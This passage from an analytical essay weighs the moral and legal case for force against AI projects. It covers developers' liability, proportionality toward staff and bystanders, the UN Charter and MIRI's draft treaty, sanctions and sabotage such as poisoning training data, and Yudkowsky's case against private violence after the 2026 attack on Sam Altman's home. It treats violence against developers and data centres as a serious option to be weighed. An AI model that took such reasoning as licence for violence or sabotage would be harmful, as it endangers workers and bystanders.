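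The probability of catastrophe that makes a developer liable to attack must lie between the driver's and the gambler's. McMahan says only that the risk must be high enough to make killing proportionate. Comparing expected deaths alone would set the threshold far too low. If a strike would kill 100 staff and a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected deaths would be equal at a probability of one in 80 million. Each person's risk of dying in the catastrophe would then be about the same as their risk of dying while driving one mile in the United States. By that standard, many people who work with dangerous viruses or nuclear weapons would be liable to attack.

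A more plausible test is how much danger the developer imposes on each person. A one-in-ten chance of death, imposed on everyone alive, seems clearly enough to create liability. One in a thousand is much less clear, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is not far above that. No argument in this literature gives an exact threshold.

Developers have a weak defence if they argue that others would build the system anyway, so their own project adds very little risk. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner at the same moment, all ten are responsible, even though the prisoner would have died without any one of them. The argument does count against bombing just one company, though. That company can still be liable to force, but bombing it would be pointless if others would build the system anyway, just as killing one marksman would not save the prisoner.

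The developers' beliefs also matter. Those who have publicly put the risk above 10% can't claim ignorance. Someone who sincerely thinks the risk is close to zero has a better excuse, but it would be perverse to make people legitimate targets for being honest about the danger. A fairer test is what a careful person in their position would believe. But careful people disagree enormously about how large the risk from AI is, so many developers bear less responsibility than the man with the revolver, who can calculate the risk by counting the chambers.

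### Engineers, guards and people nearby

Even if a company's leaders are liable, a bomb would kill whoever was in the building. McMahan raises the same problem about soldiers who do not know that their government is planning a war. He thinks conscripts in this position bear very little liability, and soldiers who will leave the army before the war starts may bear none.

A senior engineer who understands the risk and designs the training run contributes far more to the danger than such a conscript. A guard or an electrician contributes much less and may not know what the computers are doing. Staff working for other customers in the same data centre contribute nothing.

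Philosophers use two standards of proportionality. Narrow proportionality limits what an attacker may do to people who are liable. In Rodin's example, you may not shoot someone to avoid a slap. Wide proportionality limits the harm to bystanders. A strike that killed one guard to prevent a probable extinction could meet both standards. The strike would be much harder to justify if it carried a 20% chance of nuclear war, because it would endanger hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the project.

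An attacker could reduce the harm by striking at night or warning the staff to leave, though a warning would give them time to copy the model. The attacker would owe compensation to the innocent people it injured and to the families of those it killed. MIRI's Article XII requires a public statement and a later review but has no provision for compensation.

The law of armed conflict also protects most of these people because they are civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), discusses whether staff at data centres used for both civilian and military purposes could lose that protection.

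A data centre has to qualify as a military objective before it can lawfully be attacked. According to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), written after the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, a commercial data centre can qualify if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre used to train a dangerous model for sale to businesses might fail this test. It would then be lawful to attack a data centre that helps an army, but not a civilian one that is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

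### What the UN Charter allows

A state needs a legal basis for using force before it considers which targets are lawful. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. *Predictive defense systems and pre-emptive strikes under international law*, by the law firm ARROWS, identifies the Charter's two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

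Many lawyers read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally, as permitting self-defence only if an armed attack occurs. Others accept force against an imminent attack and cite a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Attacking a half-built data centre would not meet that standard, because other states would have months to deliberate.

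Article 2(4) also bans threats of force. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that relied on MAIM could therefore break the law by threatening to bomb a rival's data centres, even if it never did so.

The Security Council has much more freedom, because it can act against any "threat to the peace" without waiting for an attack. It could decide that an AI project was such a threat, impose sanctions and, if those were inadequate, authorise a strike. But each of the five permanent members has a veto, so the Council could not authorise force against the United States or China without the target's agreement. Preventive force can therefore be lawful mainly against weaker states, which are probably not running the most dangerous projects.

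States do not always respect these rules. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the 2026 American attack on Iran as part of an escalating pattern in which the United States treats the ban on force as optional. A state that bombed an AI project might likewise escape punishment. But the ban still applies after a powerful country breaks it, and each breach makes it harder for that country to object when others do the same.

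### Testing the treaty's claim to self-defence

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* bases Protective Actions on Article 51, and Scher and colleagues do the same in their version of the agreement. The argument is that superintelligence would threaten every member, and that its scale and speed may require action before it exists.

The claim is most plausible for a finished system that is about to escape and that nobody can stop by other means. Even then, it is doubtful that an accident by a civilian company counts as an armed attack by a state. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, the ICJ gave some weight to whether Iran had aimed its alleged attacks specifically at the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) examines the related question of whether the UN Charter's ban on force depends on a state's intentions.

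Article XII goes much further than that case. It would let a member strike a project for exceeding a training limit, and DeepSeek exceeded that limit with its V3 model without causing a catastrophe. Exceeding the limit is not an armed attack, and it is poor evidence that one is imminent.

The draft's precedents support coercion through the Security Council much better than they support Article XII, under which a single member could attack without the Council's approval. The Council imposed the UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea and created the commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s. It did not authorise Stuxnet or the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and it never explicitly approved the 1998 bombing of Iraq. After the Osirak raid, it unanimously condemned Israel for a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

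The members could not solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The Charter also takes priority over other treaties under its Article 103. A promise among members not to retaliate against one another's strikes would therefore not remove a non-member's right to defend itself.

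An article meant to make the ban on superintelligence enforceable could also give a hostile government an argument that the whole treaty is invalid. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if, when states conclude it, it conflicts with a rule so fundamental that they can't contract out of it. Most lawyers think the ban on aggression is such a rule. Courts could not strike out only the offending article, because the convention does not allow them to separate it from the rest of the treaty in these cases.

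Members have more freedom to accept force against themselves. For example, the African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. But an assembly of all the members must make that decision, not any single member. Lawyers also disagree about whether consent given in advance still counts if the government objects when force is used. MIRI's draft would also allow Protective Actions against members that had withdrawn, which is even harder to justify by consent.

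The drafters could fix most of this by requiring Security Council authorisation for any strike on a non-member. If the United States and China led the coalition, they would still need votes from seven of the Council's other 13 members, and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Seeking authorisation would take longer and might fail, but obtaining it would give the strike a much better legal basis than a claim that a training run was an armed attack.

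### Sanctions, countermeasures and sabotage

A state needs less justification for milder pressure. It can generally refuse visas or stop selling chips to another country unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty, though many trade agreements contain exceptions for national security.

Freezing a government's assets or suspending a treaty normally breaks an obligation, but it can be lawful as a countermeasure against another state's unlawful act. A countermeasure must aim to make that state comply with its obligations, be proportionate to the injury, and end once the state complies. It cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights, so an embargo that cut off food and medicine would be hard to defend.

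| Measure | Against a member that broke the treaty | Against a state that never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing visas or chip sales | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| Freezing state assets | Lawful if it meets the conditions for countermeasures | Lawful only if the state has broken some other duty |
| Minor cyber sabotage | Disputed, but possibly a countermeasure | Probably unlawful unless the state has broken some other duty |
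| Air strike | Unlawful without the Security Council, unless advance consent counts | Unlawful without the Security Council, except in self-defence |

A state that never joined the coalition might still have broken its duty under international law to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm abroad. A government that let a company run a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone would probably be breaking that duty. This is the coalition's best legal argument for severe sanctions on a non-member, and it doesn't depend on calling AI development an armed attack.

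The milder forms of sabotage in MAIM are less clearly illegal than an air strike, but they are not clearly lawful. *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy in West Point, argues that poisoning a rival's training data would probably not count as a use of force. Many people argue that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but no state has officially said so. Sabotage that falls short of force can still violate the target's sovereignty.

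A government might also plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to avert a "grave and imminent peril". In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the ICJ said that a distant peril could count as imminent, but only if it was already established as certain and inevitable. A 20% chance of catastrophe would fail that test, and necessity cannot excuse aggression in any case.

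### Legitimate authority and private violence

The just war tradition also requires that force be used by a legitimate authority. Medieval writers held that only a ruler with no superior could start a war, because private people could take their disputes to a court. The requirement also means that whoever starts a war has the power to end it and can answer for how it is fought. For a danger to the whole world, the Security Council has the best claim to this authority. A broad coalition has a weaker claim, and a state acting alone has the weakest, especially if it is racing to build the same technology.

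People who want states to use force against AI projects nearly always reject violence by individuals. Yudkowsky defended this distinction in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026). He argued that people can avoid lawful force because it comes from a few known sources and follows rules they can learn and obey, whereas they cannot avoid violence from strangers who might attack for reasons of their own.

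He also argued that private violence would not work, because if someone stopped one executive or company, others would buy the chips and carry on. Stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's deaths, not save 5% of the people. He compared such violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would be useless however certain the parents were of the diagnosis. On this argument, the risk reduction in the threshold formula is zero, so no probability of catastrophe could justify the violence.

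He was responding to an attack three days earlier, on 10 April, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

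The campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said he had posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. The president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, also condemned violence and intimidation, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

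More incidents followed in September. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that protesters had ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to "burn the data centers". *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local American officials and arrests at public meetings. People oppose data centres for many reasons, including electricity prices, so not all of these incidents are evidence that people fear extinction.

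Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, blamed the April attack on people who warn of extinction. According to The Verge, he called it "the logical outcome" of the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. But the attack follows from that claim only if violence by individuals would also prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky added that a danger can be real even if someone might use it to justify violence.

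Some readers of his essay thought he trusted states too much. One pointed out that governments can also use force unpredictably, and that the English Parliament fought Charles I partly because he was breaking the rules. Another objected to the comparison with puppies because someone who attacks an AI executive probably thinks the executive is speeding up the race. This reader thought a better comparison would be killing smokers to keep a child's cancer from coming back. These are fair criticisms of his examples, but they do not show that attacking one executive would slow AI development.

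Taken alone, his argument is weaker if private violence might sometimes work. Suppose an engineer could permanently disable the world's only dangerous project by killing its director. One could no longer object that the killing would achieve nothing, so the case against it would have to rest on the director's rights and the engineer's lack of authority. Many people object to preventive war on the same grounds.

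The same standards apply to governments. Force used under a treaty could meet Yudkowsky's test of being predictable and avoidable if the treaty announced its limits in advance and gave an accused state time to comply. Covert sabotage would fail that test, as would an air strike for crossing a line the attacker had never disclosed. If a private person achieves nothing by stopping one of many companies, a state that bombs one of many projects has to explain why its attack would achieve more.
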